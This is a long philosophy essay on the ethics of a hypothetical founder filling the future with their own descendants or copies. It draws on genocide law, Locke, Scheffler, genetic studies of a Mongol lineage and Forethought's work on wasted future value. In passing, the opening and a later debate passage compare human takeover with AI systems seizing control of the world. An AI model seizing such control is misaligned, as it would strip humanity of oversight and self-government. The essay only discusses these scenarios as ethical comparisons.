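A cruel founder could leave the descendants much worse off than a careless or vain one, and there is some reason to expect cruelty. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Tom Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over on its own. Davidson argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to seize power are more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy). He also thinks people are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful.

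The essay's argument about selection isn't supported by measurements. The argument also applies only to founders who seized their position, because someone who inherited a fortune or made a lucky discovery wasn't selected in the same way. The running example doesn't specify how the founder came to control everything, so the argument may not apply to it.

Davidson also sees some reason for hope, because people with such traits often treat others badly for gain, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth has less to gain from it. He adds that whether someone takes over depends more on their respect for law and for other people's freedom than on their long-term goals, and argues from this that an AI that seized power might still have fairly good values. By the same reasoning, a founder could be ruthless towards the other 99 and still want their own grandchildren to be happy.

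Many ruthless people have loved their children, and the founder has a motive for kindness that a ruler of strangers lacks. But parental love usually grows out of living with a child. A founder who spent 2,000 hours a year with a thousand descendants, as much as a full-time job, could give each one only two hours. A narcissistic parent may also love a child as an extension of themselves, and turn on a child who disappoints them. And a founder who cares only about spreading their genes would prefer 3,000 miserable descendants to 1,000 happy ones.

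On the total view, even a small chance of cruelty can give Descendants a lower expected value than Monument if the cruelty is extreme enough. Suppose the descendants will have a welfare of 10 if the founder is kind and −10 if the founder is cruel. Descendants then has the higher expected value unless the chance of cruelty is above 49.6%. If a cruel founder would instead bring their welfare down to −100, the limit is about 9%.

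The founder's love would have to benefit the descendants a lot to put Descendants ahead of Many Families. The descendants' average is 9.12, including the early deaths from inbreeding, so the founder's love would have to be worth about 1.26 points more to each of them than parents' love is worth to each child in Many Families.

The founder's character would also probably last longer among clones than among children. Children get half their genes from someone else, and they may grow up to be gentler than the founder and treat the next generation better. Clones who share the founder's temperament are less likely to do so, and if the founder was a narcissist, a thousand of them might have trouble living together.

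## What is lost when everyone else's family line ends?

In Descendants, the founder's descendants might all live well, but none of the 99 other people has a child, and the welfare table doesn't show why. If the 99 never wanted children, they might sell the founder the resources they would have used to raise them. The founder could then have a thousand descendants without taking anything from anyone. Alternatively, the founder might sterilise the 99 in their sleep. The same thousand people could exist in both cases, and every welfare figure could be the same, even though the founder wrongs the 99 only in the second.

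A founder could also buy up land and food until none of the 99 can afford a child. They may have agreed to every sale. Whether they have a complaint depends on whether the founder was entitled to buy so much.

The founder's line could also outgrow the others. If the 99 keep their numbers steady while the founder's line doubles every generation, it will have 1,024 members after ten generations, or 91% of the population. The other lines haven't ended, and belonging to a small minority isn't in itself a wrong, although a majority that large can outvote the rest and use up resources they need. If the groups intermarry, their children continue both lines.

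Many family lines die out even when no founder's descendants take over. Suppose people in a stable population have two children each on average, and the number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). A person's line dies out only if every child's line does, so the chance *q* of this satisfies *q* = e^(−2(1−*q*)), which gives about 0.2. Roughly twenty of the original hundred would therefore eventually have no living descendants even if everyone shared fairly. So the end of a person's line can't by itself wrong them. If the 99 have a complaint, it must be about how their lines ended or what they lost in their own lifetimes.

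### What the 99 lose

Some of the 99 may want to raise a child, and nothing else quite replaces that relationship. Others may not want to be parents but still care who comes after them. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that people care about this more than they realise. By "afterlife" he means only that other people live on after one's own death.

Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. Cancer researchers would probably see much less point in their work, and fewer people would want children. Knowing that we will die ourselves doesn't have this effect, since researchers happily work towards cures they don't expect to see. The asteroid also kills everyone we love, so Scheffler turns to a case where nobody dies early, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for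 more than 25 years. He finds it plausible that people in that world would fall into apathy and despair. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

Monument is close to the world of James's novel, but in Descendants a cancer researcher among the 99 still has future patients to work for. So Scheffler's argument gives the 99 a reason to prefer Descendants to Monument, even though their families end in both and the table puts them at 4 in both.

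The founder's descendants could still leave the 99 bereft. According to Scheffler, people want a personal connection to the future, so that it seems like "a party one had to leave early" and not a room full of strangers. Children provide this connection, but so do younger friends and the survival of one's community or its traditions. He explicitly doesn't limit it to biological descendants. The 99 would therefore lose much less if the founder let them teach the new children and become part of the children's lives than if the founder raised the children apart from them.

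The economist Tyler Cowen considered a case closer to the founder's in Marginal Revolution's *The mass sterilization of half of humanity* (2009). He predicted that if a freak solar event made half the planet infertile, banks would fail and governments would declare martial law. But he thought the affected countries would take in young immigrants, who might learn the local norms before the original inhabitants died. The columnist David Brooks, quoted in Bet On It's *Mass Sterilization, Reconsidered*, thought society would break down within weeks. Brooks accepted that a person without children still contributes fully to society's future, but he worried about a whole society without children.

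Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, objects that the infertility case can't show that we value future people above ourselves. The people in James's novel face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, and it may be the combination that is catastrophic. Hiller gives the analogy of a desert traveller who carries apples and oranges. Suppose having both is worth 110, having either kind alone is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0. Losing the apples lowers the value by only 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100. That doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, because the figures would be reversed if the oranges went first. Similarly, we may care so much about posterity only because we already know that we will die.

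Hiller adds that future people seem replaceable. We wouldn't call it a tragedy if our actions led to different future people, as long as there were as many of them and they lived as well. If so, the 99 might lose nothing when the founder's descendants take the place of their own grandchildren. That seems wrong for anyone who already hopes for a family. A couple who can't conceive won't be consoled by their neighbour having twins. They want to be parents to whichever child they have, even though no particular child exists yet for them to love.

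The figure of 4 might already include this loss. If it doesn't, suppose the loss lowers the value of each of the 99 lives by another 4 points, to zero. The total for Descendants then falls by 396 to 10,020, and its shortfall against Many Families grows from 384 to 780. Monument also falls by 396, to 100. So on the total view, even a loss that reduces the value of 99 lives to zero hardly affects the case for Descendants over Monument.

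If welfare depends only on how people feel, as hedonists believe, the founder could avoid some of the loss by lying to the 99 about what will happen after their deaths. But Scheffler's examples suggest that people care about the future itself, not only about how they feel when they think of it. If welfare includes getting what one wants, the lie doesn't help, because the 99 still don't get the future they want.

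### Preventing births within a group

Genocide law covers ways of destroying a people without killing its members. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) lists five acts that count as genocide if the person who commits them means to destroy all or part of a group defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion, and targets it for being that group. The fourth is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". Just Security's *Memorandum on the History of the Genocide Convention* (2021) uses the history of the term and the treaty to argue that such measures can amount to genocide without any mass killing.

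In a 1999 judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, the international tribunal for Rwanda gave examples of measures intended to prevent births within a group, including forced sterilisation, forced birth control, keeping men and women apart, and banning marriages. It added that such measures can be mental as well as physical. The number of births needn't fall, according to the tribunal's 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu. In a society where children belong to their father's group, a man from outside may rape and deliberately impregnate a woman so that her child won't belong to her people. A male founder who forced every woman among the 99 to have his children might likewise leave their people without a next generation, even though the women would have descendants.

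Children who never exist cannot be wronged, so the people wronged must be among the living. Anyone the founder sterilises loses control over their own body and the chance to have a family. But a founder could sterilise someone for reasons unrelated to their people, such as private revenge. The Genocide Convention condemns attempts to destroy a people because of who they are. Such an attempt attacks every member, including those who are too old to have children or never wanted any.

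A founder could be guilty of genocide without holding public office, because the Convention also covers private individuals. Prosecutors would have to prove an overall intent to destroy the group and show that the measures were meant to prevent births within it, though Case Matrix Network notes that they needn't show that the measures were calculated to bring about the group's destruction. A founder who wanted all the land, and merely foresaw that other families would die out, would probably lack the intent to destroy a group. "Everyone outside my family" also isn't a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The clause could apply if the 99 included a whole people that the founder wanted to eliminate. Sterilising the 99 would be a grave wrong to each of them even if the clause didn't apply.

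### Who owns the world?

If the founder only priced the 99 out, they need a different complaint. They could say that the founder owns more than anyone is entitled to.

In *Patriarcha* (1680), Robert Filmer argued that God gave Adam dominion over the whole earth and that kings hold their power as Adam's heirs. John Locke answered in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that this argument fails at every step:

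1. God gave the earth to humankind in common, and not to Adam alone.
2. Even if Adam had owned it, his heirs would have had no right to the same dominion.
3. Even if they had, no law of nature or of God settles who the rightful heir is in every case.
4. Even if one did, nobody knows any longer which family is Adam's eldest line.

Modern genealogy adds to the fourth point. In a mixing population, anyone who lived long enough ago and has living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive, so descent from that person gives nobody a better claim than anyone else.

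Locke also argued that if one man did own the world, he could starve everyone else into obedience by refusing them food. Locke thought it more reasonable to suppose that God, who told humankind to increase and multiply, gave all people a right to use the earth. They could come to own parts of it by working on them, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. A founder who takes nearly everything seems not to meet that condition.

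However, Locke thought that by agreeing to use money, people consent to unequal possessions. He held that the needy have a right to the surplus of the rich, but only to keep them from extreme want, and at a welfare of 4 the 99 aren't starving. To object that they can't afford children, the 99 need a stronger principle, such as that everyone is owed a roughly equal share of the world.

Equal shares also raise the question of whether people with more children may claim more. In the earlier example, the budget for later people is 10,000 units. Each person needs 5 units to reach zero welfare and gains 2 points from each further unit. If the original hundred people have equal rights to these resources, each has 100 units. A couple who pool their shares can raise twenty children at 10 units each, as in Many Families.

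Now suppose the 99 have 990 children between them and the founder has 1,000. There are two obvious ways to divide the resources:

| Rule | Welfare of each of the 99's children | Welfare of each of the founder's children |
|---|---|---|
| Every child gets an equal share | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Parents provide from their own shares | 10 | −9.8 |

Under the first rule, the founder's family gets just over half the resources because the founder has a great many children, and everyone else's children become much worse off. Under the second, the founder's children get a tenth of a unit each. Both rules give the children a total welfare of 100, so neither is better on the total view.

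Eric Rakowski defended the second rule in *Equal Justice* (1991). He argued that because particular people decide to have children, it is unfair to make everyone else give up part of their shares. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, in *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), agreed that parents can act unfairly by imposing this loss on others, but held that it matters whether additional children burden or benefit other people. They doubted that non-parents owe anything for benefits that parents would have produced anyway.

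Serena Olsaretti argued in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013) that it is fair to ask people without children to share the costs of raising them, because children grow up to pay taxes and fund pensions, and societies deliberately arrange for people without children to receive some of the proceeds. The founder could try this argument on the 99, who will depend on the founder's descendants for care in old age. But it would justify only a contribution towards raising those descendants, not a claim to nearly everything. The argument is also weak coming from the founder, who is the reason the 99 have no children of their own.

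Rakowski's rule works much better against the founder, but it is terrible for the founder's children, who didn't choose to have 999 siblings. Most people would feed them. A founder who expected this could have a thousand children and rely on other people to provide for them out of conscience. Limiting the size of the founder's family in advance would prevent this, but it would interfere in a choice many people consider private.

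### If the founder's line preserved every culture

Dividing resources fairly means giving individuals what they are owed, but languages, religions and styles of music don't belong to any one of the 99. They might also be worth keeping for their own sake.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view of this kind. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) explains that a conservative in Cohen's sense is biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. We value a good painting itself, not just the amount of beauty it adds to the world, so we have some reason not to destroy it even to make room for a slightly better one. If a culture is valuable in the same way, the founder can't dismiss its loss by showing that the new people will be happier.

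Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing an existing thing. In particular valuing, we care about it for what it is, regardless of its relation to us. In personal valuing, we care about it because of that relation, as someone might treasure their grandmother's battered table.

If the founder's descendants learn every language the 99 spoke, play their music and look after their temples, someone who values the music for its own sake has little reason to mourn. Cultures have always passed between unrelated people through adoption, conversion and migration, and Cowen expected this to happen in his half-sterilised world. Even if the 99 had had grandchildren, those grandchildren might have dropped the languages and let the temples fall down.

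One small family couldn't preserve all of the roughly 7,000 living languages. A thousand descendants would have to take seven each, and they would have nobody to speak them with. A far larger line could manage it, but the founder would have to let the descendants use and change the languages as their own. A language is still alive if a million people grow up joking in it and changing its slang, but not if a few curators recite it from recordings. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people keep up to preserve what they value. Descendants who maintained a religion only because the founder had assigned it to them would preserve its ceremonies without sharing its faith.

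Even a complete success would leave out something the 99 care about. They may want their own people to continue, and some peoples think of themselves as sharing a common descent. This is personal valuing, so it gives the 99 a complaint without showing that the outcome is impersonally worse. But an outsider could also value a people for what it is, and regret its end as a naturalist regrets the end of a species. Mogensen sees no reason not to rank outcomes partly by how long valuable things last. The end of a people would then count against Descendants, although it is unclear how much. The case for valuing a single family line is weaker, since one in five ends by chance and few people can name all their great-great-grandparents.

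The case for conservation is stronger against Monument than against Descendants. Johann Frick has argued that humanity is worth preserving because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Those capacities survive in Descendants but not in Monument. This argument may appeal to people who accept the procreation asymmetry, because it doesn't assume that we have reason to create happy people. Mogensen is less sure that humanity deserves to be conserved, because people are capable of so much evil. Cohen himself thought that unjust institutions weren't worth conserving, even if they were valuable in some respects. If slavery was one of the 99's traditions, the founder's descendants would be right to abandon it.

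### A lineage linked to Genghis Khan

One man's male line may already have spread across much of Asia through conquest. Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003), in *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, tested 2,123 men across Asia and found a cluster of closely related Y chromosomes, which fathers pass to their sons. The cluster appeared in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. About 8% of the men in that region carried it, which would be around 16 million men, or 0.5% of the world's total.

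The variation within the cluster suggested a common ancestor in Mongolia about 1,000 years ago, with a plausible range of 700 to 1,300 years. For the lineage to become so common in 34 generations, its share of the population had to grow by a factor of about 1.36 per generation, far too fast for chance to explain. Zerjal and colleagues proposed that Genghis Khan and his close male relatives had spread it. They had many children and often slaughtered the people they conquered, and their male-line descendants ruled large parts of Asia for centuries. The lineage was also found only within the borders of his empire, except among the Hazaras of Pakistan, many of whom consider themselves his direct descendants.

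Later work has weakened the link. *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* reports that the lineage is most common among the Kerey tribe of Kazakhstan, where 76.5% of men carry it, and that they are unlikely to have inherited it from Genghis Khan. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* suggests that he may have carried a different lineage. According to Hawks's *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde, and the Y chromosome*, a 2018 study by Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues used data from more than 18,000 people and dated the cluster to about 2,500 years ago. In their account, ordinary Mongols already shared the lineage and spread it as they moved through the empire.

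In 2026 Ayken Askapuli, Hawks and colleagues published DNA from four people in medieval tombs in Kazakhstan, a region that the family of Genghis Khan's eldest son had ruled. The three men among them all carried a branch of the cluster, but University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire’s genetics* reports that this branch is much less common today than the main one. Askapuli told Live Science for *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed* that nobody has found the remains of Genghis Khan or his immediate relatives. Genghis Khan's own lineage is therefore unknown.

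Even if the original theory were right, the result would be very different from Descendants. A family tree has about 17 billion slots 34 generations back, and a man's Y chromosome comes from only one of them. The men who carry the lineage also descend from the women their forefathers married or captured, and from those women's parents. Conquest ended many families, but the conquerors had children with women from outside their own line, so other families' lines continued through those children.

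### Does a wrongful origin make later lives worth less?

Many people alive today would not exist if their ancestors hadn't committed massacres or rapes. Their lives are not worth any less because of it. The same seems true of the founder's descendants. A descendant at welfare 10 has just as good a life whether the founder sterilised the 99 or the 99 chose to be childless. So the wrong does not seem to reduce the thousand lives' total of 10,000 points.

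One could reply that this is true but that the wrong is a further bad thing in the outcome. Forced sterilisation might make the world worse by more than it lowers the victims' welfare. But for Descendants to be only as good as a Monument in which nobody is sterilised, each of the 99 sterilisations would have to count for about 100 points, as much as the founder's entire welfare in Monument. It is hard to say whether that is too much. Mogensen notes that almost nothing has been written on how to add up justice and injustice when comparing whole worlds.

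A better reply is that the value of the descendants' lives doesn't excuse the founder. A woman who has a child after a rape may be glad that the child exists, but this doesn't excuse the rapist. Similarly, people who meet the founder's descendants could be glad of them and still say that the founder should have been stopped. The descendants can say so too, even though they wouldn't exist if someone had stopped the founder in time.

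The descendants may also owe something for the resources they inherit. They did nothing wrong, but someone who unknowingly inherits a stolen painting should still give it back. While the 99 are alive, the descendants can return what the founder took from them. Theft victims' claims usually pass to their children, but the 99 have no children, so once they die no family is left to repay.

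## How much more good could the same resources do?

The founder's thousand descendants can have good lives whatever the founder did to get the resources. But even a good future is a poor use of resources that could have done far more good. A choice wastes the share of achievable value that it gives up.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) measures the value of a future on a scale. Human extinction has a value of 0, provided that nothing of moral worth replaces us, and the best future that people could feasibly achieve has a value of 1. A future with a value of 0.3 therefore wastes 70% of the achievable value.

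In the running example, Monument can stand in for extinction, because no one comes after the original hundred. On the total view, Descendants is better than Monument by 9,920 points and Copies is better by 11,920. If Copies were the best possible use of the founder's resources, Descendants would waste about 17% of the possible gain over Monument. If the same resources could instead have supported 100,000 people at welfare 10, Descendants would waste 99% of it, even though its thousand lives would be just as good.

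On this scale, a future with a value of 0.01 is also exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction. This makes very high figures for waste harder to believe. If you would much rather have a thousand happy descendants for certain than take that gamble, perhaps you don't think that Descendants wastes 99%. Or you might think the gamble is just as good but that nobody has the right to take it.

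### Enough people, and happy ones

Christiano argued that self-interest leaves two gaps that altruism could fill. Selfish people create too few others, and they don't make sure that the people they do create are happy. The second gap could be very large. Christiano knew of no law of nature that makes productive beings happy, so the future might be full of machines that experience nothing, or of minds that crave survival and feel no joy. Those minds wouldn't redesign themselves to be happier if they didn't want happiness.

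A founder who wants many descendants closes all or most of the first gap. Some of it might remain if the founder insists on biological descendants when digital people would need a hundredth of the resources.

The second gap remains because the founder chooses people for their ancestry or their resemblance to the founder, and those people are very unlikely to be the ones who would have the happiest lives. Suppose a life on the founder's own template has a welfare of 3, and a life on the best available template takes the same resources and has a welfare of 12. A founder who makes a thousand copies of themselves creates 3,000 points of welfare when 12,000 were possible, a loss of 75%.

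A founder who loved the copies would improve their lives by giving them good homes and perhaps correcting a gene or two. But if the happiest possible person who still counts as a copy of the founder has a welfare of 6, half of the achievable value is lost however much the founder loves the copies.

Christiano suspected that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. That requires altruists to create more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. At exactly 99 times, a world without altruists would lose about 99% of the possible value, and a world where altruists controlled 1% of the resources would still lose about 98%.

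This was a guess, and Christiano described his thinking on the question as mostly hand-waving. The guess was also about altruism compared with self-interest and other wants that have almost nothing to do with making the world better. A wish for descendants is closer to altruism than those wants are, because every happy descendant adds value whether or not the founder cares about that. In the example of the two templates, altruistic spending is only four times as good as the founder's.

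Christiano was still optimistic about the future. He expected patient people to gain influence, and thought a bargain between humanity's long-term values might lead to a future only about ten times worse, by his own values, than one shaped by his values alone. That would lose 90% of the possible value, so an optimist about the future can still expect most of its potential to be lost.

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) rejects the optimism. He reconstructs Christiano's argument as three premises:

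1. The people who care most about the long-term future will have the most influence over it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's.
3. If both of these are true, the future will be good by Christiano's standards.

Crawford objects to the second premise because fanatics care about the long-term future too. Religious extremists and ethnic supremacists have detailed plans for it. In one of his models, altruists start as 1% of the population and fanatics as 0.2%, and everyone else cares mainly about the short term. The altruists spread their values at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and the rest at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

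Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but finds it just as unlikely that altruists will always spread faster than every fanatical group. He also thinks altruists will hesitate because they know that drastic action could go terribly wrong and that their own values might be mistaken. As a result, people who care less about the future may end up shaping it more. Even if altruists had all the influence, they might build AI that doesn't share their values, or give it values they would later regret.

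These are good reasons not to be confident about who will be in charge, but they don't change the two gaps. If anything, they make the founder's case more relevant, because a founder who is obsessed with descent and plans centuries ahead is the sort of fanatic Crawford has in mind. By Christiano's own argument about patience, such a person would be at no disadvantage.

### Would ordinary consumption do nearly as well?

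The 99-to-1 guess assumes that good outcomes come mostly from people who are trying to bring them about. One writer disputed this in an online debate about whether AIs with their own goals would leave a worse future than humans would. When people get richer, they spend nearly all the extra money on themselves, their families and their friends. The typical American household puts about 3% of its spending into gifts and charity. The writer expected most resources to go to consumption again if AI makes everyone vastly richer. But the writer argued that consumption makes people happy, and that happiness is just as valuable when people pursue it for selfish reasons.

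A critic in the same debate replied that consumption would produce negligible value compared with what was possible. About ten billion people are alive today, and a future built to satisfy them needn't contain many more. Someone who set out to create as many wonderful lives as possible could get far more value out of the same computers. The critic argued that, in general, the way to get a lot of something is for somebody to aim at it.

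The writer answered that few humans aim at this. Many people would rather keep nature wild than fill it with happy beings, and they prefer a small, rich population to a larger, poorer one. The critic accepted that other people's choices would lose a lot by the critic's own standards, and guessed that a future under human control would be 5 to 20 times worse than it could be, wasting 80% to 95% of its potential value. For a future under AIs that had seized control, the critic guessed 20 to 100 times worse, or 95% to 99% wasted.

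Much of this disagreement is about how much more good resources do when people use them deliberately to do good than when people consume them. If 3% of resources go to deliberate efforts and 97% to consumption, the deliberate efforts create most of the value as long as each unit does more than about 32 times as much good. Neither side had a way to measure this ratio. The critic's view seems more likely to me when a rich civilisation can design new minds, because the most valuable use of a computer could then be vastly better than a typical use. It's less obvious today, when a charity and a shop may both provide someone with a good meal.

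Economic growth is the best precedent for relying on self-interest. Hardly anyone has worked to make the whole world rich, yet it is far richer than it was. Forethought doubts that self-interest would increase value in the same way. Trade makes both sides richer, so people who want to get rich end up enriching others. But creating an additional happy person may benefit nobody who already exists. The best possible experiences might also be so alien that no one alive could have them and remain the same person, in which case people seeking their own happiness would never bring them about.

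Consumption can also do harm. Most people eat meat, although many dislike causing animals to suffer. If suffering made digital workers more productive, their owners might tolerate it too. In Monument, if the founder's shrines took a million conscious workers to build, the workers' welfare would matter far more than the founder's 100 points.

The founder's descendants belong partly to each side of the debate, because they satisfy a personal want but are also new people. The critic could still object that the founder isn't looking for the best kind of people.

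### A narrow target

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss how hard it is to find the best kind in the part of *Better Futures* they wrote together. They conclude that most plausible moral theories are "fussy". On a fussy theory, hardly any of the futures we might drift into without trying are even half as good as the best one, while on an "easygoing" theory many of them are.

One test case is a future in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. This future could still achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible. If twice as many happy people are twice as good, then staying in one solar system gives up billions of times more value than it achieves. If only conscious experience matters, machines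 built for pure bliss might be much better than these rich and active lives. But no choice is safe on every theory, because a universe of blissful machines would itself lose nearly all the possible value if knowledge and friendship matter too.

In one model, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, while the best feasible one has about 0.48.

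Suppose a founder's descendants are happy, free, numerous and fairly treated, but all alike. If the first four factors are each 0.9 and variety is 0.05, the average is 0.73, but the product is 0.033. This future achieves about 93% less value than the best feasible future in the model.

It is doubtful that the factors in a world's value multiply together. If they did, a world with no variety would be worth nothing, however many happy people it contained, but most of us would prefer a million happy clones to an empty planet. If the factors add up instead, a bad score on one of five lowers the total by at most a fifth. Some pairs of goods may multiply, since a long life is worth more if it is also happy, but showing that all of them do would take a further argument.

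The case for fussiness is stronger for theories on which value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does on the total view. A mostly great future then has to use most of the resources within reach. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable despite the light-speed limit, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about a 20-billionth of the possible value.

The future also has to use its resources in close to the best way, which may be far better than the second best. In one survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. Other kinds of minds might have much more intense experiences than ours. Presumably one arrangement of matter produces the most value from a given amount of resources, and there is no evidence that it resembles the founder.

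Other theories put a ceiling on value, as the Saturation View does, and a ceiling might make the founder's future look better. A line of descendants that came close to the ceiling would leave little to waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this depends on what the ceiling applies to:

- If it applies to the whole universe, which may hold a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny step along a very long curve. A tiny step along a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so value again grows roughly in proportion to resources.
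- If it applies only to what humanity adds, and the theory scores good and bad things separately, a trace of suffering can ruin the result. The good things can't add more than the ceiling allows, but the bad things still count heavily. On one way of modelling this, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things is too much.
- If the theory subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the ceiling afterwards, the target is wide. But suppose that millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out a million galaxies of misery. Adding one happy solar system could then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

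The last result is bad enough that I wouldn't rely on such a theory to defend the founder. But the survey covers only theories that can put a number on every future. Someone with a person-affecting view may say that if the founder creates a thousand people when a hundred thousand were possible, the other 99,000 lives are not a loss to anyone, so it's misleading to call them waste.

The argument also counts against Many Families almost as much as it counts against Descendants. If the best use of the resources would have been 100,000 people at welfare 10, Descendants achieves 0.99% of the possible value and Many Families achieves 1.03%. Like the founder, a hundred families who each want a comfortable life for their own children aren't aiming at the best future.

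People with different values have an advantage over a single founder because they can bargain with one another. MacAskill once thought that the future, if we survive, would achieve under 1% of its potential on average. His estimate is now 5% to 10%, partly because people with different values might trade. Forethought gives the example of one group that wants a pleasant human civilisation and another that wants the greatest possible total happiness. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. If one founder controls everything, the founder has nobody to trade with, and there is less chance that anyone with good values has a share to bargain with.

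### A model of selfish people who share one goal

Bargaining might reduce waste even if everyone is mostly selfish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains how with a model in which each person wants three things:

u = √x + 0.025y + 5·10⁻¹²g

- x is the person's spending on basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries. The square root means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
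- y is their spending on simulations of themselves. Each dollar adds the same amount, however many they have.
- g is everybody's total spending on something that they all value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each dollar adds the same small amount to everyone's u, whoever pays.

No one cares about anyone else's basics or simulations. Total wealth is $100 trillion.

Suppose first that one person controls all the money. Once they have spent x dollars on basics, another dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x), while another dollar on simulations adds 0.025. The two are equal when √x is 20, so the person spends $400 on basics. A dollar on the shared good adds only 5·10⁻¹², five billion times less than a dollar on simulations, so the person spends all the remaining money on simulations.

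Dividing the money equally among ten billion people gives each person $10,000. If they act separately, each faces the same choice as the sole controller did, and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations of themselves.

Suppose instead that they can make a binding agreement. If everyone gives one more dollar to the shared good, it receives ten billion dollars, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5·10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's u. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so they all agree to buy no simulations. They also cut spending on basics to $100, where one more dollar of basics would add the same amount, 1/(2√100) = 0.05. Each person gives the remaining $9,900 to the shared good.

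| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good | u for each decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | $100 trillion − $400 | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Ten billion people, by agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The agreement nearly doubles what each person gets by their own standards, without making anyone less selfish. It also needs a very large group, because with fewer than five billion people, a dollar from everyone would add less than 0.025 to each person's u, and they would all keep buying simulations.

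The sole founder cares about flourishing civilisations as much as each of the ten billion people does, but has no one to match their contribution. A founder whose wish for more copies never levels off therefore uses all the resources on copies. In the model, this happens because the founder has no partners, not because of an unusually bad character.

The agreement is hard to keep. A person who secretly kept their $10,000 while everyone else paid would get 755 instead of 505. Parfit's parents faced the same temptation with their common project. Forethought considers a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but a single person could block it by refusing. If 90% were enough, each person would hope to be in the other 10%. People might even change their values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody could expect them to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers a government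 that can tax people for goods they vote for, with power spread widely among the voters.

### When one controller does better

These results depend on the shape of people's wants, and Forethought gives cases in which spreading power doesn't help or makes things worse.

Suppose that extra spending on either private goods (x) or the shared good (g) adds less satisfaction as spending on it rises, so that u = √x + 0.1√g. A sole controller spends about 1% of the resources on the shared good. A hundred people who divide the same resources and act separately spend only about 0.01%, because each has less and still has private wants to satisfy. If the hundred can make an agreement, they spend 50%. So of these three arrangements, sharing power without a way to cooperate is the worst for the shared good.

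Next, suppose that private spending beyond the first unit is worth nothing to the person, as in u = min(1, x) + kg. With 150 units in total, a sole controller keeps 1 and gives 149 to the shared good. If *k* is 0.005, a hundred people would each keep 1 unit even with an agreement, because if everyone gave up that unit, each person's u would lose 1 and gain only 0.5. They give the remaining 50, so the sole controller funds almost three times as much of the shared good as they do.

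Finally, people may give a fixed share of their income regardless of how much good it does. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, because donors who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely give a larger share. If so, neither an agreement nor a wider spread of power changes how much goes to the shared good.

Which case applies depends on what the founder wants. A founder who would be content with one palace resembles the dictator with modest tastes, but one who wants to fill the future with their own descendants doesn't, because that desire has no natural stopping point.

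Forethought describes one way in which even a founder with sole control might choose to create flourishing civilisations rather than copies of themselves. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant people who reason as the founder does. The founder can't influence them, but might treat their own choice as evidence of what those people will choose. If the founder makes copies, the others are probably making copies of themselves, which the founder doesn't care about. If the founder creates flourishing civilisations, the others are probably doing so too. With the model's numbers, this would be enough to change the founder's choice if more than five billion such people shared the founder's general values for each one who wanted the same copies. The argument requires an unusual theory of rational choice, and the essay's authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

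### What if the shared goal is a bad one?

People who cooperate get more of what they jointly want, which may not be what is best. They may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. If a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as the same spending on a good that everyone shares, an agreement with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as one with all ten billion people. A founder's relatives could reason the same way about their family. If a large clan pooled its resources to fill the future with its own descendants, its members would be cooperating successfully with each other while excluding everyone else.

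Forethought also mentions groups that might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would have negative value, or to keep vast regions of space as nature reserves, which the authors would count as worth nothing. They would rather these groups had spent the money on personal consumption, to which they give "weak positive value", though they say this only in passing and don't quantify it. If that value extends to simulations of oneself, a galaxy full of the founder's happy copies would be better than an empty one and much better than one full of prisoners, even if it wasted nearly all of the galaxy's potential value.
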